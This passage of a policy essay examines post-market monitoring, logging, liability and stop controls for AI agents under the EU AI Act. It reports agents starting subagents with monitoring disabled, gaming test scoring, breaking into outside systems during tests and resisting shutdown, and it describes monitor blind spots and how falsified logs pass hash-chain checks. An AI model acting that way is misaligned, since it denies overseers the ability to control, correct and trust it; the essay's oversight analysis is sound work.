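| 09:18 | Use a different bank account for refunds | Edit the customer's account | Edit bank details after a correct code | Changed |
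| 09:20 | Refund the order | Pay €89 to the bank account on file | Refunds up to €100 | Paid |

Honest customers request each of these steps every day, and the agent had permission for all of them. The theft is visible only if someone notices that the code went to an email address that was two minutes old. If the thief had spread the requests over three days, the retailer would have needed to link the entries by customer as well as by session.

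*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, and regular checks of sample sequences by people who know the business. The retailer could set an alert for any refund that follows a change of email address and bank account on the same day. But some honest customers change both. If one session in 1,000 matches the pattern and one in 100,000 is a theft of this kind, only about one alert in 100 will be for a theft, and staff may stop taking the alerts seriously.

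### How long a rare fault can stay hidden

Suppose an agent makes a particular mistake in a share p of its actions, and that each action is independent of the others. The chance that n actions contain no such mistake is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, someone has to examine enough actions to bring this down to 5%. For small values of p, the number is close to:

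n = 3 / p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the mistake affects one action in 100,000, someone has to examine about 300,000 actions. How long that takes depends on how many they can examine each day.

| Logs available | Share reviewed | Actions reviewed per day | Time for a 95% chance | Average number of mistakes by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer, 1,000 actions a day | All | 1,000 | 300 days | 3 |
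| One deployer, 1,000 actions a day | 0.1% | 1 | About 820 years | 3,000 |
| Many deployers, 10 million actions a day | All | 10 million | 43 minutes | 3 |
| Many deployers, 10 million actions a day | 0.1% | 10,000 | 30 days | 3,000 |

Pooling logs across companies greatly shortens the time it takes to find a fault, but it doesn't make up for reviewing a small sample. If reviewers look at only 0.1% of actions, the agent will have made about 3,000 mistakes before they have a 95% chance of seeing one, however many companies share their logs.

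Updates make the mistake even harder for a single deployer to find. If the provider replaces the agent every two weeks, a deployer that reviews all 14,000 actions of one version has a 13% chance of seeing the mistake before the next version arrives.

These times are also optimistic because actions are rarely independent. Suppose the refund agent takes 20 actions in each conversation, and a misunderstanding at the start makes all of them wrong. The 20 actions then provide only as much evidence as one, so the pooled review needs 6 million actions and takes about 14 hours instead of 43 minutes. Some faults depend on the season or on an unusual database, so logging more actions in July will not reveal a fault that occurs only on 31 December.

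The formula also assumes that a reviewer who sees the mistake recognises it. If reviewers recognise only one case in ten, all the times in the table become ten times as long, and the 30 days become 300. If an analyst wants three cases before investigating, as in the drug safety method described earlier, the number of actions needed roughly doubles.

### Faults that no single case reveals

A reviewer may never recognise an unfair rejection from one application, but comparing rejection rates between groups can reveal the pattern. Suppose the recruitment agent had a milder version of its fault and rejected 85% of applicants with a career break and 80% of the others. If one applicant in ten had taken a break, an analyst would need about 4,600 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

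An employer that screens 1,000 applications a day would have enough data within five days. One that receives 1,000 a year would need more than four years, and the agent would probably have changed many times by then. Small employers therefore benefit most from pooling data. The comparison would help the provider decide where to investigate, but it would not prove that the agent is at fault, because the groups may differ in other ways.

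The provider can use similar tests to find out whether the agent's performance has changed. Dolin and colleagues separate changes in the data a system receives from changes in what counts as a correct answer. If many more school leavers start applying, the provider can detect this from the logs alone. If the job changes so that the old scores no longer pick out good candidates, the provider needs the employer's data on how the people hired have performed to detect it.

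Running many tests also produces false alarms. A provider that tests 200 combinations of applicant group and measure at the 5% significance level should expect about ten each time, even if nothing has changed. Statisticians can correct for this, but the corrections usually make real changes harder to detect. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to systems that make predictions and leave out language models, whose performance is harder to reduce to one number. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts over time.

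### Who holds the data?

Pooled logs could be powerful for finding faults, but in practice several companies hold different parts of them. Suppose the recruitment agent runs on another company's model. The model's developer processes every customer's inputs and outputs, but may have promised not to keep them. The agent's provider may see the tool calls and scores, and the employer knows whom it hired. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that the supplier of a tool sees only the requests that reach its own service. The email service, for example, could count the agent's rejection letters but couldn't tell whether the rejections were justified.

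*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what companies can see and control in different agent products. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent, and can see how customers use it. HubSpot lets businesses build agents on its platform using OpenAI's models. It can't anticipate everything its customers will do with these agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these gaps in information between companies. When several agents work together, the Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' logs consistent.

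Privacy limits what these companies can share. If an agent reads someone's email and books their medical appointments, its log also records their private life. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that data protection law may cover such logs and that some cloud companies offer business customers a service that keeps no logs. If nine in ten customers chose that service, the pooled review in the table would take seven hours instead of 43 minutes. That would still be quick, but the customers who opted out might well include hospitals and banks, where the most serious faults could occur.

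Less data could be shared if investigators received only totals, or records without names, and had to justify each request for identifiable data. Totals like those Sentinel collects would be enough to compare rejection rates, but finding the five-step theft would require the individual entries in order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies privacy protection for logs that investigators must piece together across organisations as still needing detailed specifications.

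### What AI developers review

People can't read millions of logs, so the largest developers have other AI models read them first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week from the company's own agents, and that people read about 50 of these. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people read at most about one in a million.

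If staff picked those 50 at random, a fault that the monitors flagged every time would have to occur about 6,000 times for there to be a 95% chance that a person would read about it. The real odds should be better, because further automatic filters select the most worrying cases. But Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the later steps, in which AI summarises the flagged transcripts and people review them.

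OpenAI has reported a more reassuring result. According to SecurityBrief, the company's monitor examined tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and issued about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own tests, but none at the highest level. If there were 30 million runs and the monitor recognised every serious case, serious misconduct would very probably affect fewer than one run in 10 million. OpenAI supports the second assumption by noting that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

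GovAI knows of no other company that has published information about such monitoring. It recommends that developers plant realistic examples of misconduct in the logs and report how many reach a person, how many that person escalates, and how long this takes. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests and compare them to the fictitious weapons that US airport security projects onto its X-ray screens. They concede that the results may make reviewers look better than they are, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

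Developers also don't monitor everything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a pilot review in which the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover agents running outside its Claude Code tool and missed every call by subagents (agents started by another agent). OpenAI has said that less than 0.1% of its traffic goes unmonitored, but even that small share could matter a great deal if an agent can move its own work into the unmonitored traffic.

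When automated review works, it can be faster than the people who have to respond. Pistillo and colleagues describe a case at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run then took two and a half hours.

### Searching old logs for a new problem

Investigators can also search old logs for faults that nobody was looking for at the time. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar cases, covering more than 141,000 test runs according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a model had reached the internet and broken into another organisation's systems.

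A fourth case, from January, became known only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. The search found the four known cases again and, Anthropic says, no others as serious.

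The search found the known cases again, which is some evidence that it worked, though only for faults that leave the same kind of trace. The search also required old records, because more than six months passed between the January incident and its discovery. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the usual minimum for high-risk systems under the AI Act, might no longer have had the logs from the incident.

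A log may also be missing because of an ordinary mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled certain safeguards for contractors who rated the company's models. The setting also switched off the logging of suspicious messages from May 2025 to April 2026. Staff could still search the raw transcripts afterwards, but they received no alerts prompting them to do so. This case involved chats, but the same thing could happen to a log of an agent's actions.

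### What the users of agents review

The companies that buy agents seem to review much less. In a survey of 203 software developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what the agents did. Some developers may not have counted logs that their tools keep automatically, but they are unlikely to learn much from logs they have forgotten about. In the same survey, 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with the amount that agents write.

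*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the developers it studied rarely watched agents live and mostly checked the finished work. Relying on that check is sensible for small tasks. But an agent can produce a correct result after reading files it had no reason to open, and someone who checks only the result won't notice.

Deployers that have to monitor an agent need to know what records it keeps before they buy it, but they often can't find out. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 leading agents at the end of 2025 and found detailed records of actions in ten. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only told users when they had reached their limit. Developers had published nothing for 135 of the study's 240 entries on safety. The study relied on public information and correspondence with the developers, so some companies may keep better records than they disclose.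 Products may also have improved since.

### Reports from users and data for governments

Some harms leave no recognisable trace in a log but are obvious to the person affected. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a system of user reports, which could therefore find faults that the provider never thought to look for. They leave open who should run it. The provider could collect reports about its own product, a customer such as a hospital could collect them from its staff, or an outside body could collect them from the public. In one of their examples, a charity gathers complaints from people denied loans by a bank's algorithm and finds that the algorithm rejects financially healthy Black applicants more often.

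The provider can match a complaint to the log and find the cause quickly, but it may prefer not to publicise the result. A charity has no such conflict of interest, but it usually can't see the log and, as with drug reports, doesn't know how many people had no trouble. Dai, Raji and colleagues make a similar point about social media. Posts about ChatGPT suggest that people used it much more for emotional support after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but without usage data nobody can say how common this was or what caused it. An outside body would also have to guard against organised campaigns of false complaints.

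Governments could collect some of the missing numbers. Stein and colleagues suggest asking companies how much people use AI systems in each industry and region, for which purposes, and how far the systems can use tools. Britain's statistics office already receives totals from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require data from businesses. Knowing how many job applications AI systems screen would have helped the authorities judge how many people a fault like the CV reader's might affect, although it would not have exposed the fault itself.

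Companies object that such figures could reveal profitable markets to competitors. A government could promise confidentiality, but Stein and colleagues warn that this can bring commercial interests into conflict with public safety. Voluntary schemes avoid some of this conflict, though the companies that volunteer may not be typical. The main objection to individual logs is surveillance. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that governments could misuse detailed records of what people's agents do, and recommends collecting no more than the risk justifies. It cites US derivatives regulation, which requires identifiable data only from traders above a certain size.

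### Can anyone trust the log?

A log is weak evidence if the agent can influence it. An agent with permission to edit its own log could remove the entries that matter, and one that can change its settings might turn logging off. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have started other agents with monitoring disabled. Reasoning traces are especially unreliable evidence of what happened because the model writes them itself. The Next Web reports that during one of Anthropic's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

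A log can be incomplete even without interference, and it usually comes from the same software that runs the agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it. One widely used program, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, the program rejects the message, asks for one call and records neither the message nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

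Many companies advertise tamper-proof logs. These often use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later changes are visible. To test this, Dai, Yang and colleagues made a program write false records in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The false records passed every hash-chain check, because a hash chain only detects changes made after the program writes the record.

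Careful reading didn't reliably find faults either. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records and gave them to three AI models. Two of the models detected about half of the changes. The third detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Human readers detected 37% of the changes.

Checking the log against a second record worked much better. The researchers kept a separate copy of the messages between the model and the program around it, which the program could not change, and compared it with the log. In one trial, this revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms in 84 unaltered records. Zhao illustrates the same idea with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments to outsiders, but the firm's mail server has delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a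 person may have used its account, but without the server's record the firm would have no reason to investigate.

A retailer could compare its refund agent's log with its bank statements in the same way. The recruitment agent is harder to check, because the email service records each rejection but not the score behind it. Its provider would have to copy every score to a separate system that the agent cannot reach, and do so before anyone suspects a fault.

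## Do duties that bite after release change what companies do?

Copying every score to a separate system costs a provider money, and the copy may reveal a fault that the provider then has to repair and report. Most companies will make these copies reliably only if neglecting them costs more, which depends on how likely they are to get caught and how much they would have to pay.

### Devices, results and processes

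*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts safety rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule prescribes a device or a step, such as a stop button. A performance-based rule prescribes a result, such as a maximum error rate, and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule requires the company to identify its own risks, plan how to control them, check whether the controls work and correct what fails.

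Food safety shows how the management-based approach works. US meat inspectors used to rely on sight and smell to check carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996, new rules required each plant to find the points in its process where it could control a hazard, set a limit at each point, and decide what to do when a batch missed the limit. For example, a plant might require chicken to reach 74°C in the oven. If a batch falls short, the plant must find and remove the cause and keep unsafe meat off the market. The plant doesn't need approval for its plan, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

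The AI Act's post-market duties cover both processes and results. Article 72 is management-based, because the provider writes its own monitoring plan and largely decides what to measure. Article 20 adds a required result, because the provider must correct the recruitment agent if it becomes less accurate than declared. But the provider chooses the declared level, much as the meat plant chooses its temperature. The stop button in Article 14 is closer to a prescribed device, although bringing the system to "a halt in a safe state" is a result.

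According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), almost all Western regulation of AI so far is management-based. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that this is the right choice, because AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules. For example, a ban on using race as an input would not prevent discrimination if a model could infer race from postcodes.

Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based rules to work best where companies differ greatly and outsiders find it hard to measure results. Both conditions hold for AI agents. But the difficulty of measuring results also makes it hard for an authority to tell whether a company's plan is working.

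Some evidence suggests that such rules change what companies do. Coglianese and Crum cite studies finding that toxic air pollution was lower in US states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illnesses fell after food producers had to write safety plans. But they warn that companies may merely "go through the motions", so someone has to audit them. A food inspector can test the meat itself, and an authority could similarly test the recruitment agent by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break.

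### Volkswagen

A performance-based rule depends on accurate measurement. US law limits a car's exhaust emissions and lets the carmaker decide how to meet the limit. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed regulators' laboratory tests. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the cars' computers apparently detected when laboratory equipment was connected. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the legal limits implied.

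The law already banned such "defeat devices", but regulators took years to discover the cheating, and did so only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road.

In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of diesel truck engines. The engines had passed laboratory tests but allegedly adjusted themselves on the road in ways that increased emissions. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest settlement, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. Volkswagen later faced a $14.7 billion judgment in a similar case. A carmaker that had used the 1998 settlement to estimate what it would pay if caught would have expected less than 1% of that amount.

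This supports measuring products in use, as post-market monitoring does, and letting outsiders do some of the measuring. Volkswagen was very unlikely to report its own defeat device. An AI provider could likewise build an agent that behaves well whenever it detects an audit. An agent might also learn to do this without its provider intending it, much as OpenAI's agents tried to fool the scoring of their test in the Hugging Face case. An authority could make its test harder to recognise by sending its paired CVs through the ordinary application form.

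### What a company gains by not monitoring

Suppose a provider can save €10 million by not monitoring its agent, and there is a 10% chance that an authority will find out and fine it €50 million. The expected penalty is 10% of €50 million, or €5 million. A provider that cares only about money will skip the monitoring and expect to be €5 million better off.

| Situation | Loss if caught | Chance of getting caught | Expected loss | Effect of skipping a €10 million monitoring programme |
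|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | €50 million | 10% | €5 million | Gains €5 million |
| Penalty doubles | €100 million | 10% | €10 million | Breaks even |
| Chance of detection doubles | €50 million | 20% | €10 million | Breaks even |
| Provider also loses €60 million in profit | €110 million | 10% | €11 million | Loses €1 million |
| €100 million penalty, but the provider has only €30 million | €30 million | 10% | €3 million | Gains €7 million |

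The fourth case may be the most realistic for a successful company. If an authority withdraws an agent from the market, the provider can lose far more than the fine, and customers may leave before the authority acts.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, derives that when some companies escape paying, the payment should equal the harm divided by the probability that the company has to pay. If skipping the monitoring leads to €20 million of harm and one such company in ten gets caught, the payment should be €200 million, so that on average companies pay for exactly the harm they cause.

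This remedy fails when the company can't pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Raising the penalty in the last row of the table from €100 million to €1 billion would therefore change nothing. To deter that provider, the authority would instead have to catch it more than a third of the time. Even that might not deter a start-up that will close anyway if its agent fails.

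Insurance could help, because an insurer that pays for the harm has a reason to check whether the provider monitors its agent and to charge more if it doesn't. But Shavell also shows that companies with few assets have less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium covers losses they would never have to bear. A law could require insurance, provided that insurers offered it, but Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points to insurance exclusions for generative AI introduced in January 2026.

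### Liability, safety regulation or both

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, while safety regulation requires precautions whether or not anyone gets hurt. The duty to monitor applies after release, but it is still safety regulation because a provider can break it before its agent has harmed anyone.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) compares liability with regulation on four points. Liability works better if companies know much more about their risks than the regulator does. Regulation works better if companies could not pay for the harm, or if victims are unlikely to sue. The fourth point is the cost of running each system. For example, letting people sue a neighbour who drops a tree on their house is cheaper than requiring a permit for every tree anyone fells.

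Liability may be enough for the refund agent, because the retailer can see the missing money, knows who supplied the agent and can sue under its contract. Liability is much weaker for the recruitment agent, because most of the rejected applicants don't know anything went wrong. It is also weak for an agent that could disable hundreds of hospitals at once, since the damage might exceed everything its provider owns. In these last two cases, an authority has to require precautions without waiting for a lawsuit.

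Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They assume that every victim sues and every company can pay, but that companies don't know how much care a court will expect. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if the court decides it was not careful enough, so its expected cost is:

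cost of care + (chance that the court finds the care insufficient × expected harm)

Suppose monthly checks of the recruitment agent cost €1 million and leave an expected harm of €6 million, while weekly checks cost €4 million and leave €2 million. Weekly checks are better overall, at a total of €6 million instead of €7 million. But suppose the provider pays for the harm only if a court finds its checks insufficient, which it thinks would happen half the time with monthly checks and 30% of the time with weekly ones. Its expected cost is then €4 million for monthly checks and €4.6 million for weekly ones, so it chooses monthly checks. If it knew that a court would always accept weekly checks and never monthly ones, its expected cost would be €4 million for weekly checks and €7 million for monthly ones, and it would check every week.

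Uncertainty can also make a company too careful, if a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing in court. But in the model, great uncertainty leads to too little care. The 1987 working paper that preceded the article uses genetic engineering, then a new technology without established standards, as its example of such uncertainty. AI agents are in a similar position now. A legal minimum level of care can correct the shortfall. Kolstad and colleagues find that this minimum should be lower than if the law relied on it alone, because the threat of lawsuits already gives companies some incentive to be careful.

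Schmitz objects that a well-chosen minimum would be enough by itself in their model, so the model does not explain why anyone needs liability as well. On this view, the better reason to use both is that some companies are much richer than others. A minimum controls the poorer companies, which have too little to lose from a lawsuit, while liability gives richer ones a reason to do more. This fits AI agents well, since their providers range from start-ups to some of the richest companies in the world.

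### Reasons not to look

The 10% chance of getting caught depends partly on the company. A provider that monitors its agent creates evidence against itself. Once it finds a fault, it has to pay for the repair, may have to report it and can expect claims from customers. If this costs €8 million, while staying silent means a 10% risk of a €50 million penalty, or €5 million on average, then staying silent is €3 million cheaper on average. Not monitoring at all is cheaper still, and is also harder to prove than a lie.

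Some under-reporting has more innocent causes. Doctors report only a small share of drug reactions, although most gain nothing from staying silent. Companies may also be too busy or unsure to report, but they have money at stake as well. Cruise left the worst part of its crash out of its first reports.

An authority can encourage providers to report faults by promising not to fine them for any fault they found, reported and repaired quickly, while keeping the full penalty for concealed faults. Providers might then release products carelessly and rely on the promise, so it should not cover faults that ordinary testing would have revealed.

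Employees often know about a fault before anyone outside does. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, so employers may not punish them for reporting. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear whistleblower protection in California too. They also recommend safe harbours, which legally protect outside researchers who test a company's models in good faith. This protection matters because testing an AI agent usually requires an account, which the provider can close, whereas the researcher in the Volkswagen case could test the cars without asking the company.

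Outside auditors can also raise the chance of detection if they see the original logs and not just the company's summary. Auditors chosen and paid by the company have a reason to be lenient, so an authority might appoint them and bill the company. If audits and whistleblowers together raised the chance of detection from 10% to 25%, the provider in the original example would lose €2.5 million on average by skipping the monitoring, even with the same penalty. The higher chance of detection would also work on a company with only €50 million, while a larger fine would not.

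### Fines in the AI Act

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a company that breaks the main duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. Under the 3% cap, only a provider with a turnover of at least €1.67 billion could face the €50 million penalty in the example.

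For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. In July 2026, the European Union extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a fine of at most €3 million for such a breach, down from €15 million. This keeps a fine from destroying a growing company, but an agent from a small mid-cap can do just as much harm as one from a larger company.

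The list of duties that carry the 3% fine omits Article 72 on monitoring and Article 73 on incident reports, but includes the duty to have a quality management system, which must cover both. A provider with no monitoring at all is therefore clearly exposed to the fine. If a provider has a good system but sends one report late, a national authority may have to rely on whatever penalty its own country has set. Article 75c, by contrast, lets the AI Office impose the 3% fine for a breach of any applicable provision.

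Fines for misleading an authority are lower, at up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Suppose a large provider has broken the rules, an authority asks it about the breach, and the authority always imposes the maximum fine. The provider pays 3% of turnover if it admits the breach, 4% if it lies and is caught, and nothing if it lies and isn't caught. Lying is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 75%. Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether a company cooperated and reported the breach itself. But if the chance of being caught is 10%, they would have to cut the honest provider's fine by 87% to make honesty cheaper.

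Article 75c also lets the AI Office impose periodic penalties, which accumulate daily until a company complies. The European Union caps them at 5% of average daily income or turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion takes in an average of €10 million a day, so it could owe up to €500,000 for each day that it refuses an inspection or fails to carry out an ordered correction. These penalties are useful once the Office knows about a fault, because the company will then almost certainly have to pay for any delay, but they don't help to find hidden faults.

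### Compensation for victims

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI systems, even if they were not negligent. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products released after that date. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after release from its own updates, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

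The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Bauer explains that it includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, for instance when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A court can also presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence or if the product lacks logging that the law requires. This reduces the advantage a company gets from having no records.

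However, the directive covers only death, injury and damage to private property or data. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves. If an emergency-call agent ranks a heart attack last and the caller dies, the family might have a claim under the directive. The applicants whom the recruitment agent rejected would have to use discrimination law, and the retailer its contract. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to deal with problems of evidence in other claims, but dropped it from its work programme in February 2025.

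### Are the authorities ready?

Member states had to designate their authorities under the AI Act by August 2025. Almost a year later, the European Union still listed delays in setting up national supervision among its reasons for amending the Act. No public overview from late 2026 appears to show how many authorities now have the staff they need, or how many have opened cases. Member states must next report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff in August 2027. The duties for recruitment systems begin four months after that, so no authority can have a record of enforcing them before then.

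The AI Office has strong powers on paper over the systems it supervises. It can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and appoint outside auditors. It can also recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules, so its budget should limit it less. The amended Act requires the Office to have adequate resources but doesn't specify a number of staff.

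If authorities are slow to hire, the 10% in the example may be too high. An authority with five inspectors and several hundred providers to supervise might not inspect most of them for years, and providers would soon notice.

### Is a stop button easier to enforce?

A system can have a stop button that is unusable in practice, because it sits on a screen that nobody watches or because the employee beside it needs a manager's permission to press it. This weakens an objection that a supporter of stop rights could raise, which is that all these duties depend on an authority that may never check compliance, whereas a system either has a stop button or doesn't.

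Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that Article 14 requires a person who can really override the system, but that a regulator can see only that the company has assigned and trained someone. Training certificates would not reveal automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors they made with an AI's help.

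The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver on board who could take over. Coglianese and Crum report that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. The driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. An inspection that morning would have found a working brake and a driver assigned to use it.

The technical part of a stop right is still easier to check than a monitoring plan. An inspector can arrive unannounced, ask the staff to halt the agent and time them. The test takes a few minutes, and the company can hardly dispute the result. An inspector can test a monitoring plan only when there is a fault to find, so they would have to plant one and come back later to see whether the company had found it.

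Enforcement matters less when the company that can stop an AI system also bears the loss from its mistakes. A retailer will stop an agent that is wrongly paying out the retailer's money, even if no inspector is checking. An employer loses little when its agent unfairly rejects one good applicant out of 1,000, and stopping the agent leaves its staff with 1,000 CVs to read. Without outside pressure, that employer has little reason to stop the agent or tell the provider what went wrong.

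## When can later correction replace a live stop, and when can it not?

An employer with little reason to stop its own agent does less damage if the provider soon finds and repairs the fault. Later correction can largely replace a live stop when the harms are small, recurring and repairable. It can't replace one when the first failure could kill people or destroy something irreplaceable, although in some of those cases a live stop would also come too late.

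### The case for relying on correction

The argument for relying mainly on results and correction begins with the "liability sponge", the person who watches an agent and takes the blame for its failures. Perez traces the term to a 2015 paper on automated aviation by M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang. The legal scholar Melanie Fink has applied it to Article 14 of the AI Act. According to Nannini and colleagues, she also sees that more intense oversight goes with weaker safeguards of other kinds. For example, a company that pays someone to watch its agent may feel less need to test it.

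Speed makes the problem worse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that produce streams of tiny actions "whose continuous review would defeat the very autonomy that motivates the deployment". Reviewing only the overall pattern avoids this, but often reveals a harm only after it has happened. Perez writes that the law on oversight "requires a human where the human is the weakest link". On this view, a company would do more good by paying engineers to study the results and repair the faults than by paying for someone to watch its agent.

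Few authors, if any, conclude that correction should replace the live stop altogether. Baum and colleagues keep live intervention in their scheme, and Perez wants more ways to halt an agent, including some that work without a person. Both accept the criticism of human overseers but not the conclusion that companies can do without a stop.

### The case for always keeping a stop

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control and guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It covers only the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that these models would have to accept shutdown, and to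 fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) already treats loss of control as a serious risk, and defines it as a situation in which a model "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down".

The UK government takes a similar position. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *Burnham* (Self, 2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Control means more than a stop button, since a regulator that can recall an agent also has some control over it. But a recall may take days, which might be too slow for a system that improves itself.

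The best argument for this position is that correction depends on early failures that people can see. Perez points out that a more capable system may be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect, and may limit itself to misbehaviour they would miss. A fall in recorded incidents could mean that the danger had become harder to see. A provider that waits for incidents before it acts might see none until a very serious one. A person with a stop button can at least react to something nobody predicted, if they notice it.

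However, a rule that a model must accept shutdown is different from a switch that shuts it down. In one set of experiments that Perez reviews, most models became more likely to resist shutdown when researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over the user's. Training may work better than instructions, but Microsoft would still need a control outside the model. Its general standard for responsible AI, from 2022, requires that overseers understand how to interrupt a system but, according to Perez, does not require developers to build a way to do so.

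The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would turn the principle into law. It would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after certain incidents. Congress has not passed the bill. Perez objects that the Secretary could use this power only after an incident, when harm might already be done.

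### How the layered proposals work

Most of the detailed proposals combine several controls. Nannini and colleagues distinguish retrospective oversight, which reviews actions afterwards, from real-time oversight, which lets a person intervene as actions happen, and continuous oversight, which monitors the system as a whole. They argue that retrospective review is not enough when irreversible actions leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In that case, the provider needs confirmation prompts, a way to undo actions where possible, and limits on the agent's independence that each deployer can adjust.

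They also propose a way to keep confirmation prompts from stopping all work. Suppose the refund agent asks a clerk to approve a €900 refund. The email telling that customer about the payment has to wait, but the agent can keep serving everyone else. If the clerk approves the refund the next morning, the system must check that the facts still hold before paying, because a colleague may have already paid the customer. Prompts could also depend on the case. A lender might ask a person to decide only when an applicant's credit score is close to the cut-off, where a mistake is most likely to change the result.

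Gardhouse and colleagues are more sceptical that the usual emergency tools will work. They argue that someone must specify in advance which events should trigger a kill switch, which is often impossible for an agent in an unfamiliar situation. This objection is strong for automatic switches but weaker for a person with a button, who can respond to an event nobody listed. Their other criticism also applies when a person is in control. Article 14 assumes that overseers can understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible, both of which they consider hard to achieve.

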